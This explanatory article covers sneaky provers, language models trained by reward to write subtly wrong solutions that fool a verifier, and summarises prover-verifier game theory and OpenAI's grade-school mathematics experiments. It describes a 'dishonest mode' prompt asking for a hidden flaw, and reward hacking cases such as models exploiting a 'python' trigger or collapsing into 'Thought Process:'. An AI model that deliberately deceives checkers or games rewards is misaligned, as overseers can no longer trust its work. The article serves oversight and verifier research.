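# Training Models to Write Subtly Flawed Solutions: Sneaky Provers and the Verifiers They Train

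## Why a verifier needs flawed solutions, and where they come from

A verifier is a model that judges whether a solution to a problem is correct. It reads the problem and the solution and returns a score, often the probability that the solution is correct. Some verifiers, which researchers call critics, also explain their judgement in words. Most verifiers are language models trained on solutions already marked right or wrong, so training one requires wrong solutions, preferably ones that are hard to tell from right ones.

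One way to get flawed solutions is to train a second language model to write them. This model, called a sneaky prover, earns reward when its solution is wrong and the verifier accepts it. The verifier then trains on the sneaky prover's output, the sneaky prover trains against the improved verifier, and this cycle, called a round, repeats. Researchers have tried this in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning and software. Whether it works depends largely on whether the sneaky prover's flaws resemble the mistakes models make when they are trying to be right.

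### What a verifier is for

An early example comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected 8,500 grade-school word problems, called GSM8K, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models to solve them. The models often made mistakes, and one mistake usually ruined the rest of the solution. So the team had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one that a verifier scored highest. This improved performance about as much as making the model thirty times larger.

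A verifier can also supply the reward for training another model. Its errors then matter more, because the model being trained will repeat whatever the verifier accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. It separates false positives, where the verifier accepts a wrong response, from false negatives, where it rejects a correct one. Verifiers built from language models tend to err towards accepting. On the mathematics test MATH-500, one of them accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Among the exceptions, one reward model in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

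A verifier trained or tested only on correct solutions can get a perfect score by accepting everything. *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) describes a checker for sequences of software calls. The checker accepted all 45 valid sequences, but at first it caught only 57–80% of the errors planted in corrupted ones. After repairs, it caught 98%.

Language models also need training to verify solutions reliably. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) includes several examples of an untrained verifier contradicting itself. In one, the verifier calls an elapsed time of 140 hours incorrect, recalculates it, gets 140 hours again, and then accepts the wrong answer it had just rejected.

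Wrong solutions that are easy to spot are also of limited use for training a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier much smaller than the model it was judging still did well, and suspected that it often relied on coarse rules of thumb. Accuracy began to fall when the verifier chose among more than 400 candidate solutions, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that fool it. A sneaky prover is trained to produce such solutions.

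### Three sources of wrong solutions

A natural error is a mistake that a model or person makes while trying to be right. A planted flaw is one that a person, a fixed rule or a prompted model inserts on purpose. A learned flaw comes from a model trained by reward to get mistakes past a verifier.

A word problem from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) can show all three. Aliya is 3 years old. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father?

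| Solution | Working, with the flawed step in bold | The flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9. Her father is 5 × 9 = 45. | None |
| Natural error | Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9. Her father is **5 × 3 = 15**. | The last step multiplies Aliya's age instead of Shawna's. |
| Planted flaw | Shawna is **3 + 3 = 6**. Her father is 5 × 6 = 30. | A rule has swapped a multiplication for an addition and recalculated the rest. |
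| Learned flaw | The father is five times as old as Shawna, and Shawna is three times as old as Aliya. So Shawna is **3 × 5 = 15**, and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. | The solution restates the problem correctly, then applies the father's multiplier to Shawna. |

Of the three wrong solutions used as illustrations, the natural error and the planted flaw are invented, and the learned flaw is a condensed version of a solution that OpenAI published from the third round of training a sneaky prover. Without the labels, a reader would struggle to tell which source each came from. The sources differ in which mistakes appear, how often, and in what context. Those differences only show up across many solutions, so one example can't show whether two sources are alike.

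**Natural errors** have the great advantage of being the mistakes that a verifier will meet in use. In principle, one can collect them by sampling many solutions from a model and keeping the wrong ones, but it is hard to find out which ones are wrong. Cobbe and colleagues compared each final answer with the answer key. This takes little effort, but as they point out, some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and enter the training data as correct. In the problem above, a solution that gave Shawna's age as 3 + 6 = 9 would pass.

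Finer labels take people time to produce. For *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024), teachers marked the first wrong step in incorrect solutions to grade-school problems, producing only 1,002 judgements. Large collections of labels can also be unreliable. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the judgements on single reasoning steps in PRM800K are wrong.

Flawed solutions also become scarcer as models improve. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that people could find flaws in summaries from the more capable models about 20% less often than in summaries from the smallest, and that the remaining flaws were harder for a model to point out.

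**Planted flaws** come with labels, since whoever inserts a flaw knows where it is. The label still needs checking when a model inserts the flaw. *FormalRx* (2026), which studies translating mathematical statements into a formal language that a computer can check, started from 17,000 correct translations. A model prompted with a list of error types used them to make 70,000 wrong ones. About 56,000 of these compiled, and 52,521 passed a second model's check of the labels.

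The larger worry is that planted flaws may be unlike real mistakes. Fixed rules produce whichever errors their templates make easy. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) planted errors in symbolic logic, and its templates produced so many slips like confusing "and" with "or" that the researchers had to rebalance the mix to make room for faults such as circular reasoning. Even planted errors that closely match real ones may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the rule-made errors covered nearly all the mistakes the model made in multiplication, but training on them did not teach it to correct itself.

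**Learned flaws** change as the verifier changes. OpenAI explains that once the verifier has trained on a trick, the trick stops working in the next round and the prover has to find another. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reproduces prompts that give the sneaky prover the true answer and ask it to write a detailed, coherent-looking solution that ends in a different answer. The prompt alone would produce a planted flaw. The flaw becomes a learned one because the prover is then trained with a reward that depends on the verifier's score.

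Comparing these solutions with the answer key is enough to label them wrong, but it does not show which step went wrong. The weakness is that the reward does not require the mistake to be one that anyone would make. If the verifier overrates a certain phrase or layout, using it may be the prover's easiest way to get a high score.

### How the training works

These experiments all use two kinds of training. In supervised training, a model is given an input and the output it should produce, and is adjusted to make that output more likely. For a verifier, the input is a problem with a proposed solution, and the output is the label "correct" or "incorrect".

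Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt, not an example answer to imitate. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random and learns over many trials that heating a cold room, and leaving a warm one alone, brings more reward. For a language model, each attempt is a whole solution, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. This suits a sneaky prover because nobody has a stock of solutions that fool the current verifier, so the prover has to find them by trial and error. A helpful prover, its counterpart in many of these games, trains in the same way but is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.

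Left alone, this process can carry a model a long way from normal writing. Many training recipes therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

total reward = *r* − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

Here *r* is the score, *π* is the model in training, *π*₀ is the model it started from, and *β* sets how strongly drift from *π*₀ is penalized. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It can be estimated by sampling solutions from *π* and averaging the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each one is under *π* than under *π*₀. A solution that is now 100 times likelier contributes about 4.6. With *β* at 0.05, that subtracts 0.23 from the reward, so the change increases the reward only if the score rises by more than 0.23.

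Without such a penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit errors in the reward, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage a faulty reward can do but does not correct the reward.

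Developers have been moving away from this penalty. In *Lecture 10* of the course that goes with the textbook, Lambert lists recent systems trained without it, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and adds that rewards from a programmed check are much less prone to exploitation than rewards from a learned model. A sneaky prover, however, takes its reward from a learned verifier, so exploitation is still a concern. The penalty may also help by holding the wrong solutions close to what the starting model would have written, which should keep them somewhat nearer to natural errors, though the formula doesn't guarantee this.

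A model is reward hacking when it scores highly without doing the task in the intended way. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes this as learning to cheat at a task instead of solving it. Familiar, milder cases include long, confident answers that are no more useful than short ones. In a stranger case recounted by Gupta and Joshi, researchers built a fault into a checker so that it wrongly rewarded responses containing the trigger "python". The model found the fault during training, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. In another study, the judge tended to reward phrases that usually open a piece of reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

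The idea needs adjusting for a sneaky prover, because its task is to fool the verifier. Here, a hack means getting a wrong answer accepted without making a reasoning mistake worth learning to spot. With the judge just described, "Thought Process:" followed by "75" might earn as much reward as the careful wrong solution in the table. A verifier trained on it would learn to score solutions with that phrase lower. This fixes a real weakness but doesn't help the verifier catch the next solution that mixes up two people's ages.

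### Misleading text as a test for critics

An early test of critics, in 2022, used misleading text that people had written for it. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries, using supervised training on criticisms written by people. Each summary covered a passage's information on one topic. To test whether the critics helped human readers, the team had paid labellers list every fault they could find in a summary, some unaided and some with eight machine-written criticisms to draw on.

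The summaries came from a model, from a person doing the task honestly, and from the same person trying to mislead. The instructions for misleading summaries were to write answers that were clearly wrong but would take readers a long time to recognise as wrong. A writer might contradict a detail buried in the passage, or leave out something important that was easy to overlook. The writer also wrote down the criticism that a careful reader should make.

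That last step let the researchers check whether labellers had found a known flaw. The check was needed because labellers with machine help found about 50% more faults overall, but they might have been accepting bad criticisms of good summaries. Unaided labellers found the known flaw 27% of the time and assisted labellers 45% (each ±5 points). The writers of the misleading summaries also judged the criticisms and accepted nearly the same share from both groups (71% with help, 73% without), so the gain is unlikely to have come from lower standards.

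In the commentary *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team reproduces one of these misleading summaries, picked at random. It stated that Israeli soldiers came to take Yafa's mother in the winter of 1990, when they had actually taken her father. The critic caught the error, and so did a reader working without it. The colleague calls the misleading summaries the cleanest evaluation in the paper and guesses that natural errors would give the same result, but says this is much harder to measure. The case for planted flaws was that they could be counted, though nobody had shown that they resembled the faults in the model's own summaries.

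They were also slow to make, since a person had to read a passage and devise each one. Saunders and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, and did not know whether their results would hold if they used it to train both the writer and the critic. They also hoped to see concrete examples of training that produces systems that mislead their supervisors.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied critics to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), and Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a sneaky prover on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). In a single sentence of their paper, Kirchner and colleagues suggested that their prover might serve as "a tampering model for training critique models", which would automate what labellers did by hand in 2022. They based this on a pilot study, whose design flaws they acknowledge,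 in which people working under time limits became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as the prover's training went on. They did not train a critic on those solutions, and their verifier returns a score without an explanation.

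## What the theory of prover-verifier games promises

The idea of testing a verifier against a prover that may cheat comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. In an interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985, a verifier with limited computing power exchanges messages with a far more powerful prover that may lie, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, set out two guarantees such a verifier must meet. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim. Soundness means that no prover can convince it of a false one, except with a small probability called the soundness error.

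Both guarantees hold for every input, whereas accuracy is an average. If a model answers 90% of algebra questions correctly, a student still can't tell whether its answer to a particular question is right. In the proofs that Amit and colleagues study, a person writes the verifier's procedure and proves that it is sound. That is hard for solutions written in ordinary English, so other researchers have tried to make a verifier learn the procedure by playing a game against a prover.

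### One prover and a yes-or-no question

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made both players neural networks. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question, and its loss is −log of the probability it gives to the right answer. The prover sees the same question and sends the verifier one message. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whether or not that is correct. There is no separate sneaky prover, because this loss trains the same network to help the verifier when the answer is yes and work against it when the answer is no.

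The outcome of the game depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the players commit at the same time, the natural outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If one player (the leader) commits first, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses its strategy knowing that the other player (the follower) will see it and make its best reply. The players may also learn the question before, between or after these choices, which gives eight possible orders.

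| Order of play | Does equilibrium guarantee a complete and sound verifier? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier commits before the prover does and before seeing the question (two orders) | Yes | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, then see the question (one order) | No, although every complete and sound pair is an equilibrium | The verifier ignores the prover |
| The prover commits, then the verifier, then both see the question (one order) | No | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
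| The verifier sees the question before committing (four orders) | No | The verifier adopts a fixed answer to that one question |

A small game shows why the prover should not go first. The input is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the verifier has to say whether it is 1. The prover wants a "yes" whatever the digit. It can commit to sending the true digit or to always sending a blank, but it can't send a false digit. If it sends the true digit, the verifier gives "yes" no probability whenever the digit is 0, so the prover's loss is infinite. If it sends blanks, the verifier can do no better than 50–50, and the prover's loss is 1 (taking logarithms to base 2). The prover therefore prefers to send blanks. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people lose track of what is true.

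If the verifier goes first, it can commit to outputting "yes" only when it receives a 1. The prover's best reply is to send a 1 whenever it has one. If both choose their strategies at once, this good outcome is still an equilibrium, but so is a bad one in which the verifier ignores the messages and the prover gains nothing by making them informative. In the bad equilibrium, neither player can improve the outcome by changing its strategy alone.

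Some games in this family don't need the verifier to commit first. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the prover commits first because the soundness proof constructs an opponent by playing the prover's fixed strategy against itself.

### The first experiments

Anil and colleagues tested their game on two tasks. One was a version of the digit game with 16 possible messages. The other used 10 × 10 pixel images, each with a small red or blue plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of the image. The prover told it where to look and always argued that the plus was blue.

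Training for a Stackelberg equilibrium takes a lot of computation because each update to the leader must account for how its opponent will respond. The team instead updated the two networks in turn, aiming for a Nash equilibrium, and then checked whether the resulting verifier was sound. High accuracy during training would not have shown this, since the verifier might only have learned to detect an accidental cue in its current prover's messages. So they froze the verifier and tried to fool it by training the prover further and by optimizing the messages directly.

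In the digit game, the verifier scored 1.0 against both attacks while accepting every true claim. In the image task, it scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimized messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover also accepted every true claim, but it scored 0 against both attacks. The paper's tables label these scores precision, but a verifier that accepts true claims can't have a precision of 0. The label in the captions, specificity (the share of false claims rejected), fits. The image results come from the best point in the best of four training runs, because the verifier's performance kept fluctuating.

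When an image had no blue plus, the prover learned to send the location of the patch that looked most like one, which is an early and very simple example of a learned flaw. The prover did this while it was still searching for a weakness in the verifier. The theory doesn't require this behavior, because once the verifier rejects every false claim, the prover would do equally well by sending the location of any other patch.

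### From answers to written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game so that the verifier judges a written solution instead of answering the question itself. They also split the prover into two roles. For a problem *x*, the helpful prover writes *h*(*x*) and the sneaky prover writes *s*(*x*). The verifier gives any solution *z* a convincingness score *v*(*x*, *z*) between 0 and 1. Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The two guarantees then become:

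- **Completeness:** for every problem, *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem and every prover in the chosen class, if the prover's solution has *c* = 0, then it also has *v* = 0.

Completeness here requires the helpful prover to solve every problem. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* later removes this requirement by separating correctness from ease of checking.

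The verifier's utility counts the two provers' solutions equally:

*R*_V = −½ E[*l*(*v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)))] − ½ E[*l*(*v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)))]

E is the average over problems, and *l* is a loss that equals zero only when the score matches the truth. The provers share a reward, again with equal weight on each role:

*R*_P = ½ E[*r*(*v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)))] + ½ E[*r*(*v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)), 1 − *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)))]

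The second number given to *r*, which Kirchner and colleagues call *q*, records whether the solution fits the prover's role. It is 1 for a correct solution from the helpful prover or a wrong one from the sneaky prover, and 0 otherwise. The reward *r*(*v*, *q*) can take any form that meets two conditions:

- Fitting the role always pays more than not fitting it: *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for any two scores.
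- Among solutions that fit the role, a higher score pays more: *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂.

Without the first condition, the sneaky prover might get the highest reward by writing correct solutions, since these are usually the easiest to get a verifier to accept.

Theorem 1 assumes that the provers can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. Under this assumption, a verifier and a helpful prover satisfy completeness and soundness if and only if they form a Stackelberg equilibrium with some sneaky prover, with the verifier moving first.

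### The proof on a single problem

Suppose the provers can write only three solutions to the age problem from the previous section, whose answer is 45. The first is correct and ends in 45. The second restates the problem carefully but mixes up two multipliers and ends in 75. The third is just "He is 3." A prover's reward is 1 + *v* for a solution that fits its role and 0 for one that doesn't, and the verifier's loss is the squared gap between its score and the truth. The table shows how the provers would respond to three different verifiers.

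| Scores for 45, 75 and 3 | Helpful prover's best reply | Sneaky prover's best reply | Verifier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 45, earning 2 | 75 or 3, earning 1 either way | 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 45, earning 2 | 75, earning 1.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.8, 0, 0 | 45, earning 1.8 | 75 or 3, earning 1 either way | 0.02 |

The first half of the proof shows that a complete and sound verifier, the one in the first row, is part of an equilibrium. The helpful prover already has the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover earns 1 from either wrong solution and would earn 0 from the correct one, so it can't gain by switching. The verifier's loss is zero, so it can't improve either.

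The second half starts from an equilibrium and shows that the verifier must be complete and sound. Because the verifier moves first, it can choose the scores in the first row and get a loss of zero. So any equilibrium must have zero loss, which rules out the other two rows once the provers make their best replies. A helpful prover that wrote a wrong solution would earn 0 when it could earn at least 1, so this can't happen in an equilibrium either.

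Suppose the verifier uses the scores in the second row, but the sneaky prover writes "He is 3." The verifier then makes no mistakes on the solutions it sees, so its loss is zero, even though it would give the 75 solution a score of 0.4. This still isn't an equilibrium, because the sneaky prover could raise its reward from 1 to 1.4 by switching to 75. The soundness guarantee therefore depends on the sneaky prover finding the 75 solution.

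### Why the theorem does not promise subtle flaws

In the first row of the table, the sneaky prover earns no more for the careful mistake than for "He is 3." The same holds in the general proof, where Kirchner and colleagues let the sneaky prover write "an arbitrary incorrect solution". Once the verifier rejects every wrong solution, they all earn the same. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the sneaky prover's final solutions to be subtle or to resemble natural errors.

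The sneaky prover produces useful flaws earlier, while the verifier still has a weakness. In the second row, the 75 solution is the sneaky prover's only best reply, and training on it would repair the verifier. But the prover learns to write whichever wrong solution scores highest, even if that solution only exploits a phrase the verifier overrates.

The guarantee for the verifier is much stronger. A sound verifier rejects every wrong solution, so it would catch natural errors too, even if the sneaky prover had never written one. It might still reject some correct solutions. If a problem had two correct solutions, the verifier could accept one and reject the other, and all the conditions of the theorem would still hold as long as the helpful prover wrote the accepted one. Such a verifier would be safe to use with its own helpful prover but could reject correct solutions from another model.

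These guarantees depend on assumptions that language models don't meet, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. A language model chooses its words by probability and can represent only some of the possible mappings from problems to solutions. Training may never lead it to the 75 solution, and then the verifier's weakness would go unnoticed. Training neural networks also isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently. In practice, the team uses rewards that differ slightly from those in the theory, and settles for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that is rarely fooled by a limited set of attacks.

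The proof also assumes that a perfect verifier is among the available choices, and uses this to show that the loss at equilibrium is zero. But a small model may not be able to judge every solution correctly. Suppose the verifier in the toy case can't tell the 45 and 75 solutions apart and must score them the same. Its best choice is 0.5, for a loss of 0.25. If "He is 3" scores lower, the sneaky prover writes the 75 solution every time. A convincing flaw can therefore remain at equilibrium, but only because the verifier can't learn to reject it. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) analyses an idealized game between a helpful searcher, a sneaky searcher and a generator. The sneaky searcher also affects the equilibrium of that game, where it helps determine how readily the generator accepts what it receives.

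### The cost of allowing only one message and no errors

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found that the protocol of Anil and colleagues gives up much of the power of interactive proofs. Its prover sends only one message, and its guarantee requires that the verifier never accept a false claim. This limits it to NP, the class of problems for which a verifier can quickly check a written proof. Interactive proofs with several messages and a small chance of error reach PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, which researchers believe is much larger than NP.

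If the verifier is simply allowed to make errors, a valid interactive proof need not be an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day show this with a game in which the prover claims that a number from 0 to 3 is odd. One verifier accepts every odd number from an honest prover and accepts an even number at most 5/8 of the time. These error rates add up to less than 1, which is enough for a valid interactive proof under their definition. But the honest prover can change its message for the number 2 and raise its chance of acceptance there from 3/8 to 5/8, without lowering its chance on the odd numbers, so this proof is not an equilibrium.

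They argue that an equilibrium need not be a valid proof either, because the verifier minimizes its average loss. When one input is very common, getting it right can lower that average even if the verifier does worse on the others.

Their remedy is a game with several messages in which the players' losses depend on the worst case instead of the average. The verifier tries to minimize the sum of its worst error on true claims and its worst error on false ones. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the approximate equilibria of this game, with the verifier leading, are exactly the valid interactive proofs. But worst cases are hard to find from a finite set of examples, and the leading player still has to anticipate its opponent's reply. Calculating this is impractical for large networks, and their experiments omit it.

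Letting the verifier ask questions did have some benefit. One task was to decide whether two graphs, networks of points and lines, have the same structure. When the verifier could pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for its match in the other, it learned to classify nearly all the valid cases. When the prover could send only a single message, the verifier's performance didn't improve.

In a second task, GPT-4o-mini planted a subtle bug in one of two solutions to each programming problem, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover, and another copy of GPT-4o-mini judged the code. After eight rounds, the verifiers in every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The new protocols with several messages had the largest gain, around 11%. Because the provers argued about bugs that a prompted model had planted, the experiment does not test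 whether a prover can learn to write realistic bugs.

The restriction to one message matters less for school mathematics, where a reader is meant to be able to check a written solution without asking questions. The requirement of zero error is a bigger problem, because Theorem 1 has it too and no language model is likely to meet it.

### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

None of these theorems about written solutions shows that training will reach the equilibrium. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, address whether it will for a game over single reasoning steps. A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution. Its opponent, which they call a generator, is a sneaky prover that tries to make a correct step wrong by rewriting it. The generator earns +1 if the rewritten step is wrong and the verifier accepts it,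 0 if it is wrong and the verifier rejects it, and −1 if it is still correct. The verifier earns +1 for a right judgement and −1 for a wrong one.

The first theorem shows that this game has at least one Nash equilibrium. Steps have a maximum length, so only finitely many are possible, and the players' average rewards vary smoothly with the probabilities of their choices. A standard result from 1952 then guarantees an equilibrium.

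The second theorem concerns how fast training converges. Juneja and colleagues add the penalty from the previous section for drifting from the starting model, along with a bonus for varied output. They also use an update rule that takes the previous step into account, which dampens the tendency of competing learners to cycle instead of settling. Under these conditions, they conclude, the squared distance to a unique equilibrium after *t* updates is at most *C* × *ρ*^*t*, where *C* is a constant and *ρ* is less than 1, so the bound shrinks by the same proportion with each update.

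This conclusion also requires the penalty to be strong enough to outweigh the players' effects on each other. Suppose one player chooses *x* to maximize −*βx*²/2 + *kxy*, and the other chooses *y* to maximize −*βy*²/2 + *kxy*. Each objective has a single peak in the player's own choice, as the argument requires. But if *k* is larger than *β* and both players move away from zero by the same small amount, each gains by moving further, and they never return. The theorem also concerns the probabilities of the players' choices, whereas training adjusts a network's weights. Juneja and colleagues note this difference in a footnote and say they do not claim to find the equilibrium in practice.

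Reaching an equilibrium does not guarantee a good verifier. Under the rewards alone, a verifier that rejects every step is in equilibrium with a generator that writes only wrong steps, because the verifier is always right and the generator would lose a point by writing a correct step. The training guards against this by making half of the verifier's examples correct steps from reference solutions.

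Juneja and colleagues also work out how the drift penalty shapes the flaws. Against a fixed verifier, and with the penalty alone, the generator's best strategy is

*π*(*a*) ∝ *π*₀(*a*) × exp(*V*(*a*)/*β*)

Here *π*₀(*a*) is the probability that the starting model writes step *a*, and *V*(*a*) is the average reward for writing it. Two wrong steps that fool the verifier equally often therefore keep the relative frequency they had in the starting model. In Theorem 1 the sneaky prover earned the same reward for either flaw, whereas here it more often writes the one that the starting model was more likely to write.

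How much this helps depends on *β*. Training raises the probability of a wrong step that always fools the verifier, relative to one that never does, by a factor of exp(1/*β*), which is about 7 when *β* is 0.5 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1. A step that becomes 22,000 times rarer relative to others will hardly ever appear in training, so the generator could still collapse onto a few tricks in practice. Juneja and colleagues take the formula as proof that it can't, because no step's probability reaches zero. The penalty also preserves the frequencies of the errors the starting model makes when rewriting a correct step, which may differ from those of the errors it makes when solving a problem.

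## The grade-school mathematics experiments

In July 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published the experiment that founded this line of work, using a training method that was not proven to reach an equilibrium. Over several rounds, they trained a language model to act as a sneaky prover, which wrote wrong solutions to grade-school problems, and trained a verifier on the results. They mainly wanted large models to write legible solutions, meaning ones that people could check, and they used a small model as a stand-in for the people. They used the sneaky prover to expose the verifier's weaknesses, and studied the flaws in the sneaky prover's solutions less thoroughly than they studied the helpful prover's solutions.

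### One round of training

The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier's initial training (pretraining) used about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's. Both models had light extra training on mathematical text, including derivations written by people. The problems came from Cobbe and colleagues' GSM8K dataset, plus 100,000 similar ones generated with ChatGPT. The team checked the generated problems but accepts that some of the answers may be wrong.

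The researchers split the problems at random into two halves, one for training the prover and one for training the verifier. A verifier that has memorized the answer to a problem can use it to score solutions, which it could not do on a new problem. The split keeps such scores out of the prover's training.

Each round starts by training the verifier on solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with as many correct solutions as incorrect ones from each source. In round 0 there are no earlier provers, so every wrong solution is a natural error by the starting model. In later rounds the team replaces some of these with newer solutions, including the sneaky prover's, and keeps the total number per problem the same.

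The verifier learns from pairs. Given a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem *x*, it produces a score *V* for each, and training minimizes

loss = −log *σ*(*V*(*x*, correct) − *V*(*x*, incorrect)) + *λ* × (average of *V*²)

*σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. (The paper's formula lacks the first minus sign, but the description after it requires one.) If the correct solution scores 1.5 and the incorrect one 0.5, *σ*(1) is about 0.73 and the first term is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the term rises to 1.31. This term depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to all the verifier's scores for a problem would not change it. The second term, weighted by *λ*, prevents such shifts by pulling the scores towards zero.

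A single model plays both prover roles, with the role chosen at random for each problem. In either role, the prompt asks for a detailed explanation of every step. For the sneaky role, an extra passage headed "dishonest mode" asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid. It tells the model not to point out the flaw and warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious or the answer stays the same. The model has to avoid the correct answer without being told what it is.

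The team then trains the prover with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the main run, the round ends once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

Both models then return to their starting weights, and only the verifier's new mixture of training data carries over to the next round. The sneaky prover in round 3, for example, has to learn from scratch how to fool a verifier that has already trained on the tricks from rounds 1 and 2. Because the prover always starts from the same weights, the number of training steps it needs can be compared across rounds.

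### The Signed Relative Convincingness reward

The team tried several rewards for the prover and got the best results with one they call Signed Relative Convincingness. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role. Subtracting the batch's average score from each solution's score gives a centred score *V*′. The reward is then:

- *V*′, if *V*′ is above zero and the solution fits the role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one);
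- −*V*′, if *V*′ is above zero and the solution does not fit the role;
- −1, if *V*′ is zero or below, whether or not the solution fits.

Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions with centred scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. The table also shows what the helpful prover would earn for the same batch.

| Solution | Centred score | Final answer | Sneaky prover's reward | Helpful prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
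| A | 2 | Wrong | 2 | −2 |
| B | 1 | Correct | −1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | Either | −1 | −1 |
| D | −2 | Either | −1 | −1 |

The sneaky prover gets a positive reward only for A. It loses 1 for B because B is correct and has a score of 1; with a score of 2, it would have lost 2. It loses 1 each for C and D because they are less convincing than average, regardless of whether their answers are correct.

This reward breaks one of the theory's two conditions, that a solution fitting the prover's role must always earn more than one that doesn't. The sneaky prover loses only 0.5 for a correct solution with a centred score of 0.5, but loses 1 for a wrong one with a score of −0.5. The team deliberately put convincingness ahead of being wrong, and found that training went better than with a reward that followed the theory. The choice may also help explain why the flaws became subtler. If a crude mistake drops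 a solution below the batch average, the prover earns no more than it would for the least convincing solution in the batch, so the reward favours keeping most of the text sound.

### Whether the verifier became harder to fool

Within each round, the helpful and sneaky provers both became steadily more convincing to the verifier. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose but slipped towards the end of each round, perhaps because the two provers shared weights. The sneaky prover wrote many correct solutions at the start of each round, and its accuracy took longer to fall below 10% in each successive round.

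Shared weights could also have caused that delay by making it harder for one model to learn two opposite jobs. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers that had only the sneaky job, against verifiers of several sizes from five rounds. One kind of attacker was trained with the reward described above, another with a stricter reward that gave priority to being wrong, and a third with only the verifier's score. All three needed more training steps to fool verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against versions from after round 0. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute could still be fooled by two of the three attacks until round 4.

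This is the best evidence in the study that the verifier learned something lasting, because the attackers start afresh each time. It has two weaknesses. The team tuned the smaller verifier's mixture of old and new solutions by checking whether robustness rose across rounds, so that rise is partly a result of the tuning. They reused the mixture at the other sizes, which makes the larger verifier's result more persuasive. The attacks also closely resembled the training, and the authors acknowledge that a fuller test would use a wider variety. Failing to fool a verifier in 8,000 steps is a much weaker result than the soundness that Theorem 1 describes.

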